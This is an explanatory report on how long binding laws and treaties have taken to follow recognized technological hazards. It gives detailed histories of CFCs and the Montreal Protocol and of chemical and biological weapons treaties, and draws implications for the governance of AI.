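# How long binding rules take to follow a recognized technological hazard, and what this implies for AI

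## What is being timed: warnings, rules and the steps between them

Regulatory lag is the time between the recognition that a technology is dangerous and the first law or treaty that creates a legal duty to address the danger. Some governments have acted within months, but some hazards went without binding rules for decades after experts had clearly described them. Interest in the subject has grown with artificial intelligence (AI), because past lags offer a starting point for estimating when binding rules on AI might arrive.

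Six cases supply most of the evidence: chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer; chemical and biological weapons; recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms; the testing of nuclear weapons; social media; and AI itself under the European Union's AI Act. Their durations are hard to state because writers do not all use the same start and end points. "Ten years" may mean the time from a scientific paper to the signing of a treaty, or from an accident to the first fine.

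### Why the timing matters

When a rule comes late, the technology does harm in the meantime and becomes harder to change. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem as a dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, people could still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what to change. The harms become clear only after firms deploy it at scale and everyone else adjusts to it, and by then owners, employees and customers rely on it and resist control. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, in which the conditions that favour one tend to undermine the other.

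History refutes the strongest form of the dilemma, in which every attempt at control is futile. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power and air and water pollution in the 1960s and 1970s, and also on the longer history of the car. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial democracies have since managed many such risks well. They did best where the technology was new but the route to harm was familiar (a new factory still emits known pollutants), where engineers could build in caution from the start, as in civil aviation, and where the risk came from research rather than products already in use. They did worse with newly identified causes of harm, with risks that depend on how people and politicians respond to an innovation, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI has at least the last two of those features.

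Even in the favourable cases the rules came late. Manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators made them cut emissions. The article counts this pattern as a success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change before the rules take effect. A ten-year lag in regulating a hazard that builds up slowly allows roughly ten years of damage, but if the hazard strikes once and can't be undone, a rule that comes a year too late is useless.

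Waiting also does not guarantee that governments will use what they learn well. The article sets Collingridge's work beside that of Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who considered fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch a stock can sustain. Political pressure pushes managers towards the optimistic end of the range of estimates, so overfishing continues despite laws against it.

Legal scholars call the general difficulty the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. "Inability" is too strong for cars, where regulators did eventually set rules. For AI the mismatch is larger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts prepared under a mandate from the 2023 AI Safety Summit, observes that the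 best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years. Technical change can also make a rule's design outdated. Some current rules decide which precautions a developer must take by how much computing power was used to train its model. Developers have since learned to raise performance by using more computing power when the model is answering, which a training threshold does not measure.

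Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", a phrase already used in the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the first edition's warning that, after a sudden leap in capabilities, waiting could even "make mitigation impossible".

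The evidence dilemma overlaps with Collingridge's dilemma, but the two describe different risks of waiting. Collingridge argued that waiting leads to a loss of control, because too many people come to depend on the technology. In the evidence dilemma, the risk is the harm itself, which could arrive before anyone depends on the technology. The evidence dilemma also includes the drawbacks of acting too early, which the usual statement of Collingridge's argument leaves out.

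Developers already have some of the missing evidence. They know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they publish only part of this. A disclosure law could shorten the wait for evidence without settling what the final rules should be. The first edition mentions two other ways to ease the dilemma: safeguards that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, and requirements that developers supply evidence of safety before releasing a model.

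### Where the clock starts and stops

The *first warning* is the first published scientific or expert statement that names the hazard and explains how it would cause harm. The weakness of this starting point is that historians choose it in hindsight, picking the warnings that came true from the many that experts made.

*Official acknowledgement* is the first time a government or international body formally treats the hazard as real. After that date officials can no longer claim not to know about it, so a lag counted from it measures political delay more than scientific delay. A *triggering event* is an accident, discovery or use that makes the hazard visible to the public and to politicians. Lags counted from a triggering event tend to look short because the event creates the political will that was missing, and because they leave out any earlier years of warnings. The order can vary, since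 a disaster may reveal a hazard that no expert had described, and some hazards are regulated without any disaster.

*Adoption* is when negotiators or legislators agree the text of a treaty or law. *Entry into force* is the date the text becomes law for those it binds. The *application date* is the date from which people must obey a particular duty, and one law can have several. *First enforcement* is the first time a regulator, prosecutor or court acts against someone for a breach.

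### How a treaty becomes binding

States first negotiate a text, often at a United Nations conference, and then adopt it. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines adoption as the formal act, such as a vote, by which the parties establish the treaty's form and content. Adoption alone does not oblige any state to carry out the treaty.

States usually sign the treaty next. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that, where a treaty requires ratification, signing authenticates the text and expresses a state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process, but does not bind the state to the treaty. Once it has signed, however, the state must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose before deciding whether to join.

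Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, and in many countries it needs parliamentary approval. Some states use "acceptance" or "approval" instead, which have the same legal effect according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. A state that did not sign the treaty can join later by accession. Governments send the documents recording their consent to a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. The treaty enters into force when it meets the condition in its text, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. If the text sets no date or condition, the default is that every negotiating state must consent first. A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, so it can be in force for years without binding the country where the hazard lies.

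These steps can take far longer than the bargaining. One example is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies them. The General Assembly passed the first resolution calling for a conference in December 1966. Delegates met in the spring of 1968 and again in the spring of 1969, and adopted the text on 22 May 1969, about two and a half years after the resolution. The Convention needed 35 ratifications or accessions to enter into force, which it did on 27 January 1980, just over thirteen years after the resolution.

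### How an EU regulation becomes binding

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the text. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each work out a position on it, and negotiators from all three institutions then reconcile the versions in meetings known as trilogues. Parliament and Council must both adopt the same final wording. The EU publishes it in its Official Journal, and it enters into force on the date it specifies or, failing that, on the twentieth day after publication. A regulation then applies directly in every member state, with no ratification. (A directive, the EU's other main form of law, obliges each country to pass legislation of its own.)

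A treaty may take a decade to enter into force after adoption, whereas an EU regulation usually does so within weeks, and the longer wait comes afterwards as its duties are phased in. For example, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives August 2026 as the general application date of the AI Act as amended in 2026, but December 2027 or August 2028 for the main duties on high-risk systems. The EU therefore looks faster when timed to entry into force than when timed to the day a company must comply.

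National statutes have a simpler path, but it can still be slow. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal AI documents and found that several of those enacted took more than a year from proposal to enactment, with a maximum of 664 days. The 664-day provision concerns a research fellowship programme at the National Weather Service, and a 445-day example concerns AI training for government purchasing staff, so neither restricts a dangerous technology. The figures also cover only bills that passed, and only the time after they were drafted.

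### Why pledges and guidelines do not count

This report counts only *binding rules*, meaning laws, regulations and treaties that create legal duties, because a company or government can abandon a pledge without breaking any law. The distinction matters for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, but that most AI risk management remained voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices legal requirements.

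Liu defines the end of the lag slightly differently. Public statements and preliminary consultations "alone do not end the lag", but opening a formal regulatory review does, and so does a funded programme of support for affected workers. A review can close without producing any rule, so counting only binding rules is safer for comparing cases over a century. However, this narrower test misses voluntary guidelines, which sometimes reduce a danger well before any statute does. Scientists who follow such guidelines faithfully may be safer than firms that ignore a law. A long lag before a binding rule therefore does not prove that nobody acted.

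### Lag, delay and the 2013 notes

Few people have tried to measure these intervals across technologies. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote up some rough estimates in June 2013 and posted them on the forum LessWrong in 2017 as *Regulatory lags for New Technology*. Gwern distinguishes two intervals that people often confuse. *Regulatory delay* is the time officials take to permit a feasible technology, such as a new drug. *Regulatory lag* is the time they take to react to a technology already in use. Software has mostly needed no permission, so it is subject to lag.

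| Technology | Where the notes start | State of the law in the notes | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Possible from 1998, large from 2005 | No US statute by 2013 | Over 5 years |
| Self-driving cars | Vehicles complete a US military research agency's desert race, 2005 | First state law, Nevada, 2011 | Over 6 years |
| Computer and telephone hacking | Phone-network tricks discovered in the mid-1960s | US statutes in the mid-1980s, serious enforcement from 1990 | About 30 years |

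Gwern counts from when the technology becomes feasible, not from when somebody recognises a hazard, so the figures do not transfer directly to the definitions above. They are also loose. The hacking statutes came about twenty years after the mid-1960s, and the police operations of 1990 about twenty-five years after. The thirty-year figure fits only if one counts to the mid-1990s, when prosecutions were still sporadic and light. The Nevada law is an odd end point for a lag because Google had lobbied for it to get its cars tested and certified, so it looks more like the end of a delay in getting the cars approved.

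High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, shows how much the measured lag can depend on the choice of dates. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, published rules that halted trading in certain shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. These binding rules came five weeks after the crash and twelve years after high-frequency trading became technically feasible in 1998. Gwern did not count them as a response because they did little about the trading itself, and also excluded German legislation because the business was in New York and London. By that standard, the lag had not ended by 2013 and had already lasted eight years if measured from 2005, or fifteen if measured from 1998.

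A reader of the notes added aviation, where the first British rules came 17 years after the Wright brothers' 1903 flight and the US Air Commerce Act came 23 years after it, in 1926. Gwern concluded that AI could go through a "takeoff", a rapid rise in its capabilities, over half a decade or more without meaningful political control. A handful of cases chosen by one person, with generous rounding, is weak evidence for that conclusion, but the cases make the question concrete enough to test with better dates.

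Each of the six cases ends with a table of its dates and the durations between them, as defined above. The table names the jurisdiction or treaty, since the first binding rule anywhere may come long before a rule in the country that matters most. If a hazard still has no binding rule, the table gives the duration as "more than" the time elapsed so far. Statisticians call such a case *censored*, because only a minimum duration is known.

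## CFCs and the ozone layer

Governments signed the treaty against chlorofluorocarbons more than thirteen years after the first warning, although people often cite it as proof that governments can act quickly on a technological hazard. The first national rules came much sooner but covered only the uses that were easiest to give up.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, dates the invention of CFCs to 1928 in *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). CFCs replaced more hazardous substances in household refrigerators, and by mid-century manufacturers also used them in air conditioners, plastics and spray cans. They were useful because they do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing at ground level, but their stability also made them dangerous.

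### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation. With less ozone, more of that radiation reaches the ground, causing more skin cancers and cataracts and weakening some immune responses.

Most pollutants break down or wash out in rain before they can rise that far. CFCs survive, and over several years air currents carry them into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

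Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone through two reactions. First, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then loses its oxygen to a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a harmless compound, so even trace amounts of CFCs matter.

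### From the first warning to the aerosol ban

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* on 28 June 1974 that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone. James Lovelock had already detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out how chlorine could destroy ozone. Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a large and growing source of that chlorine. They estimated that the gases would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and could reach 10 to 30 times their concentration at the time. The paper counts as the first warning because it described both the hazard and the mechanism, although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

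Official acknowledgement took only a year. In June 1975 a US federal task force called CFC releases a legitimate cause for concern and recommended restrictions unless new evidence removed that concern. Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays the same year, to take effect in 1977. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in September 1976, but thought regulation could wait up to two more years while research continued.

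The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration published their final rules on 17 March 1978. Companies had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols by 15 October and stop filling cans with them by 15 December. The lag from the first warning was 3.7 years to publication and 4.3 years to the first deadline. Sweden had announced its own ban that January, but measuring to that announcement shortens the lag to publication by only two months.

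CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, which accounted for about half of American CFC use. Manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon propellants or simple pumps, often at lower cost. Many shoppers had stopped buying CFC sprays before the ban, and one large manufacturer, Johnson Wax, had stopped using CFCs in 1975. Replacements were harder to find for refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and the cleaning of electronic parts, and the 1978 rules did not cover these uses. The EPA proposed looking at wider limits in 1980, but the Reagan administration did not pursue them. A figure of "about four years" is therefore the time taken to reach a partial ban in one country.

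### Seven years of talks without cuts

International work began before the American ban. In 1977 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) convened a meeting that agreed on a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, which dealt mainly with research. Norway hosted a group of like-minded governments in 1980, and they decided to press for a convention. In response to a proposal from Sweden, UNEP then set up a working group of legal and technical experts, which started drafting the convention in January 1982.

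The drafters disagreed over which controls to adopt, and each side favoured a policy that would cost it very little. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, later known as the Toronto Group, wanted limits on aerosols, which several of them had already imposed at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. It had adopted one in 1980, and its factories had spare capacity.

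Changing scientific estimates made it harder to argue for urgency. The National Academy's central estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7% in 1976 to over 16% in 1979, but its later reports gave ranges of 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. A minister who followed those reports could reasonably have thought the danger was receding, although world CFC production had started to rise again.

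On 22 March 1985, negotiators adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The Stimson Center explains that they settled for a framework treaty because they could not agree on substance. The Convention obliged its parties to cooperate on research and future measures, but it did not require anyone to cut CFCs. It counts as a binding rule, yet a government could comply with it fully while its factories produced more CFCs.

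The Toronto Group also secured a resolution that called for negotiations on a protocol, an additional treaty with actual controls, and for a conference to adopt it, in 1987 if possible.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in *Nature* on 16 May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna conference. Their instruments at Halley Bay, a research station on the Antarctic coast, showed that October ozone had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. The loss was far larger than models had predicted for any region by that date.

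The models lacked a process that happens only in extreme cold. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, describes how a ring of wind around Antarctica, the polar vortex, traps very cold air in which clouds form. Reactions involving the cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that attack ozone. In 1985, however, some scientists thought shifting winds or the solar cycle might explain the hole.

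Formal negotiations on the protocol opened in December 1986 and lasted nine months. At the informal workshops held beforehand, industry representatives were more than observers for the first time. UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, sounded out difficult delegations in private and drafted compromises. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer.

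The Montreal Protocol's original terms were modest. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. The Protocol also restricted trade in the controlled gases with countries that didn't join, which the Stimson Center considers a significant incentive to join. By one count in the Center's study, only 15 companies made the gases when concern over the ozone hole began.

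The Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, fifteen and a half months after signature. The Vienna Convention had entered into force only in September 1988, a year after states signed the Protocol negotiated under it.

### From cuts to phase-outs

A 50% cut would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without stopping it, because CFCs last so long in the air. The parties began strengthening the controls soon after the Protocol took effect. In London in June 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they moved the date to 1 January 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

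The Protocol has two ways to make such changes. An *amendment*, which can add new chemicals or institutions, binds only the states that ratify it. An *adjustment* tightens the schedule for chemicals already on the list and binds every party without new ratification, normally six months after formal notice. The London meeting used both. Its adjustments took effect in March 1991, but its amendment, which added chemicals and created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, took effect only in August 1992. The adjustment procedure removed one of the slowest steps in treaty-making, though only for parties that had already accepted the Protocol.

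The fund helped bring China and India into the Protocol. India had worried about depending on richer countries for the new technology. Every state has since joined.

The Montreal Protocol has been amended five times. The latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in October 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs. HFCs do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

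### What broke the deadlock

Governments signed a treaty 28 months after scientists found the ozone hole, but suspicions of the problem date from the early 1970s. The Stimson Center's study begins from "a problem discovered in 1985" and mentions those suspicions later. It also cites an observer who thought the phrase "the ozone hole" had captured public attention.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates deliberately left the ozone hole out of the talks because nobody could yet say what had caused it, and bargained instead over predictions of a gradual worldwide ozone loss. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, also gives the hole a limited direct role. He puts more weight on a 1986 international scientific assessment, which gave governments a common and authoritative statement of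 the risk from growing CFC use.

The timing supports the view that negotiators of the Montreal Protocol were not acting on proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Aircraft flew through the hole in August and September 1987 and gathered strong evidence that chlorine was responsible, but scientists announced the results two weeks after the signing. The agreed 50% cut is also consistent with this view, since negotiators who blamed CFCs for the hole would have had little reason to stop there.

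Delegates still had the ozone hole in mind, although the negotiators had formally set it aside. Karen Litfin, a political scientist, argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole changed the context of the talks and made precautionary arguments more persuasive. Benedick accepted that the publicity may have influenced some participants. The extent of that influence cannot be determined from the official record, because delegates could worry about the hole without citing it.

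A rival explanation credits DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop production if credible evidence showed the gases were harmful, but it opposed regulation and wound down its search for substitutes around 1980. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and that September it endorsed international limits. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argued that the company saw a commercial advantage in controls that would move customers to more expensive products.

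When the Montreal Protocol was agreed, chemists knew of promising replacements for CFCs, but companies still had to test their toxicity and build the plants. The popular account, in which DuPont already had the replacements and then allowed the treaty to happen, therefore has the order wrong. DuPont also resisted a complete phase-out after Montreal. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

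DuPont's change of position in 1986 still mattered because it weakened the strongest domestic opposition to an ambitious American stance. The threat of regulation helped cause the change. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and a settlement gave the agency a deadline in 1987 to decide on further controls. American producers could expect rules at home whatever other countries did, so a treaty that also bound their foreign competitors became more attractive. The Stimson Center also finds that industry opposition fell once companies saw controls as inevitable.

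Diplomacy best explains why the signing came in 1987. The Vienna resolution had named that year as the target before the report of the ozone hole appeared, and the working group had already spent three years identifying the disagreements. But that work had produced no cuts, so a timetable alone was not enough. The new assessment and the producers' change of position help explain why governments accepted controls in 1987 that they had refused in 1985. The hole probably added pressure before the signing, but its effect was much clearer afterwards, once scientists had established its cause and the parties returned to tighten the schedule.

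### The recovery so far

The Ozone Secretariat reported after the November 2026 meeting of the parties to the Montreal Protocol that they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The gases already released will take decades to clear. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that under current policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Antarctic date is about 79 years after the protocol was signed. The executive summary of the next assessment is available and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

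The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the least severe in over two decades, with a maximum ozone deficit more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex. It would have been even larger at the chlorine levels of 2000, and NOAA still expects recovery later this century.

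Some emissions continue despite the phase-out. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, eight years after the final deadline for ending its production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced emissions to illegal production and use in China. Other emissions are legal because the Protocol exempts *feedstocks*, ozone-depleting chemicals used up in making other products. Its drafters expected very little to escape. Reimann et al. (2026) put typical losses at 3.6% of production, compared with 0.5% in their reference case, and calculated that continued losses at the higher rate could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). MIT gives the recovery date as 2066 without the delay and 2073 with it. Those dates must be based on a different measure of recovery from the UN assessment's, which projects that ozone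 outside the polar regions will recover by 2040.

### How the starting date changes the answer

The Montreal Protocol was signed 13.2 years after Molina and Rowland's paper but 2.3 years after the report of the ozone hole, so the choice of starting point changes the delay almost sixfold. The longer interval includes years when the science was uncertain and governments were already regulating some uses of CFCs. When the hole was reported, a framework treaty, a negotiating group and a target year were all in place, so the shorter interval is weak evidence of how fast governments can respond to a shock they have not prepared for.

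In the table, official acknowledgement dates from the US task force's report. Durations are in years, and those in the third column are approximate because they run from mid-June 1975.

| Rule and date | From first warning (28 June 1974) | From official acknowledgement (June 1975) | From triggering event: report of the ozone hole (16 May 1985) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aerosol rules published, 17 March 1978 | 3.7 | 2.8 | Rule came first |
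| US ban on making CFCs for most aerosols applies, 15 October 1978 | 4.3 | 3.3 | Rule came first |
| Vienna Convention adopted, with no required cuts, 22 March 1985 | 10.7 | 9.8 | Treaty came first |
| Montreal Protocol adopted and signed, 16 September 1987 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Montreal Protocol enters into force, 1 January 1989 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Protocol's freeze on CFCs applies in industrial countries, 1 July 1989 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 4.1 |
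| Protocol's CFC phase-out applies in industrial countries, 1 January 1996 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 10.6 |
| Protocol's CFC phase-out applies in developing countries, 1 January 2010 | 35.5 | 34.5 | 24.6 |

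## Chemical and biological weapons

Governments outlawed poison gas shells in 1899, almost sixteen years before any army carried out a successful gas attack. Unlike with CFCs, the rule came before the damage, but it failed in the first major war that tested it. A complete ban on chemical weapons did not take effect until 1997. Biological weapons came under the same treaty as gas until diplomats separated the two in the late 1960s. The ban on possessing biological weapons took effect 22 years before the chemical one, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

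### The 1899 declaration

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called a peace conference at The Hague in 1899 to limit the growing destructiveness of war. On 29 July the delegates signed a declaration on gas. Its text, reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, commits the parties not to use projectiles whose "sole object" is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. It entered into force on 4 September 1900, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*.

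No army relied on such shells in 1899, so the signatories gave up very little by making the promise. But they had to guess how gas would be delivered, and they assumed it would be in shells. The declaration also applied only in wars between its parties, and it lapsed once an outside state joined the fighting. The United States had refused to sign, so its entry into the First World War in April 1917 would have ended the declaration's force in that war even if every army had obeyed it until then.

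On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry 150 to 168 tonnes of chlorine towards the opposing trenches, according to Arms Control Law's *First modern chemical warfare* (2013). Because the gas came from cylinders, Germany could say that it had kept to the wording of the 1899 Hague declaration. On 18 May, a British minister conceded in Parliament that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles, but insisted that its purpose was obviously to prevent the spreading of gas (Hansard, 1915). That September, the British also released chlorine from cylinders.

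The loophole in the 1899 text only partly explains why the ban failed. A second Hague conference had prohibited poison and poisoned weapons in 1907, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and that rule did not mention projectiles. Artillery and mortars later delivered most of the gas used in the war, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, so both sides ended up doing what the 1899 text explicitly forbade. Better drafting would have removed an excuse, but a general who expected the enemy to use gas would still have had no court or inspector to appeal to.

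Estimates of the harm vary. NTI gives more than 100,000 deaths and over a million casualties. The figures in 1914-1918-online add up to 496,000 killed and wounded, but they cover only the four countries with dependable data, which do not include Russia.

### From Ypres to the Geneva Protocol

After the war, the victors first imposed a ban on Germany. The Treaty of Versailles, in force from January 1920, forbade it to make, import or possess chemical weapons. Two years later, at a naval conference in Washington, five powers signed a treaty that banned the use of gas in war. The US Senate approved the treaty without dissent, but France disliked its rules on submarines and never ratified it, so it never entered into force.

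The League of Nations had meanwhile taken up the subject with little enthusiasm. According to Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the League's military experts advised in 1920 that limits on peacetime production would not restrict the use of gas in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani added that nobody could stop the use of gas without stopping its manufacture, which was harder to prevent than the manufacture of guns. Many war gases, including chlorine, had ordinary commercial uses.

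The breakthrough came at a conference on regulating the arms trade, which opened in Geneva on 4 May 1925. Three days later the American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry saw that this would leave them unable to respond in kind to a neighbour that could make its own gas. They would accept limits on trade only if everyone gave up using the weapon. The legal committee could not agree that international law already forbade its use, and the military committee wanted to leave the question to a later conference. On 5 June Switzerland pressed for something more definite, and Burton suggested reusing the gas article from the failed Washington treaty. The delegates signed the resulting agreement on 17 June.

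Governments therefore spent less than six weeks of the ten years between Ypres and the Geneva Protocol bargaining over the proposal that produced it. They could agree quickly because the text already existed and they had argued about the subject for five years. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had a similar advantage.

The Protocol's ban on biological weapons was almost an afterthought. Poland asked for it in May, but the drafting committee left it out, and on 8 June the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski argued for putting it back. He said that states could produce germs more easily and cheaply than gas, and "with absolute secrecy", and that an epidemic would spread further than its users intended. Burton had no instructions on the subject but agreed immediately. As in 1899, governments readily gave up a weapon that none of them yet depended on.

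### A promise not to strike first

The Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but does not restrict developing, making or storing them. Its parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as a contract. A party was not bound by the ban when fighting an enemy outside the Protocol, and if one party broke the ban, its victim could retaliate in kind.

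Many governments spelled this out in reservations, statements that limit what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. France declared in 1926 that the Protocol would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, ignored the ban. The Netherlands kept the right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones, a position the United States later copied. Germany, Switzerland and Mexico made no reservations. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the reservations turned the Protocol into "a no-first-use agreement only".

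The Protocol entered into force on 8 February 1928, but the United States took almost fifty years to ratify it. The Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied against it, and the Senate returned it to President Truman in 1949 without having voted on it. President Nixon resubmitted it in 1970, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee objected to the administration's view that the Protocol allowed the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. A compromise came only in December 1974, and the United States deposited its ratification on 10 April 1975.

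The main powers of the Second World War did not use gas weapons against each other, although they had large stocks and much deadlier agents than in 1918. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), an American government review, lists three users of lethal chemical weapons after 1918: Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China, and Egypt against royalist forces in Yemen. Only Italy plainly broke the Protocol, because Japan had signed but not ratified it and Egypt was intervening in the civil war of a country that had not joined. None of the victims could retaliate with chemical weapons. This pattern suggests that much of the restraint came from fear of retaliation rather than from the Protocol, and a state that relies on retaliation has a reason to keep its stockpile.

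The same review wrongly states that, as far as anyone knew, no country had used biological weapons in modern times. Japanese units had spread plague in Chinese cities from 1940, and after the war American officials had shielded the scientists responsible from prosecution in return for their data.

### Why diplomats separated the two weapons

Disarmament talks after 1945 dealt with chemical and biological weapons together and made no progress for many years. To break the deadlock, Britain submitted a working paper, which CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* dates to 6 August 1968, proposing to negotiate on biological weapons first and leave chemical weapons for later.

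There were practical reasons to ban biological weapons first. Armies had fought with gas, several still counted on it as a deterrent, and nobody would trust a ban without inspections of chemical plants, which the Soviet Union would not accept. Few generals had similar plans for germs, because a disease takes days to act and may infect the attacker's own troops. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against the weapons, also argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons, so developing biological ones would mainly show poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it. The Soviet Union and its allies at first opposed separating the two, arguing that a treaty against one weapon would make the other look acceptable.

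On 10 July 1969, British minister Fred Mulley told Parliament that he had submitted a draft convention in Geneva that day. The convention would ban the production and possession of biological weapons as well as their use, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

Richard Nixon had meanwhile ordered the first full American review of the subject in over fifteen years. He announced the outcome on 25 November 1969 in the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*. The United States would give up all methods of biological warfare, limit its research to defence and dispose of its stocks because, he said, the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also endorsed the principles of the British draft.

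The policy on chemical weapons was different. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, told officials to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". The United States would not use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, but would keep them to deter an attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

The United States destroyed its biological weapons between 1971 and 1973, before any treaty required it to. Counting only binding rules therefore leaves out the largest voluntary reduction in this history.

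### The Biological Weapons Convention

After Nixon's decision, the main obstacle was Soviet opposition to a separate treaty. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition in March 1971 and submitted its own draft. On 5 August the two superpowers presented identical texts, and negotiators finished on 28 September. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, less than four years after the British working paper.

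Reaching agreement quickly meant accepting a convention with no system of verification. The American delegation had at first wanted a study of verification before anyone drafted a ban on possession. Hansard (1971) notes that the final text came from the Soviet redraft rather than directly from the British one. It also records a member of Parliament asking whether the government would try to restore a provision for automatic investigations by the UN Secretary-General when a state complained of a biological attack. Under the final text, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a veto.

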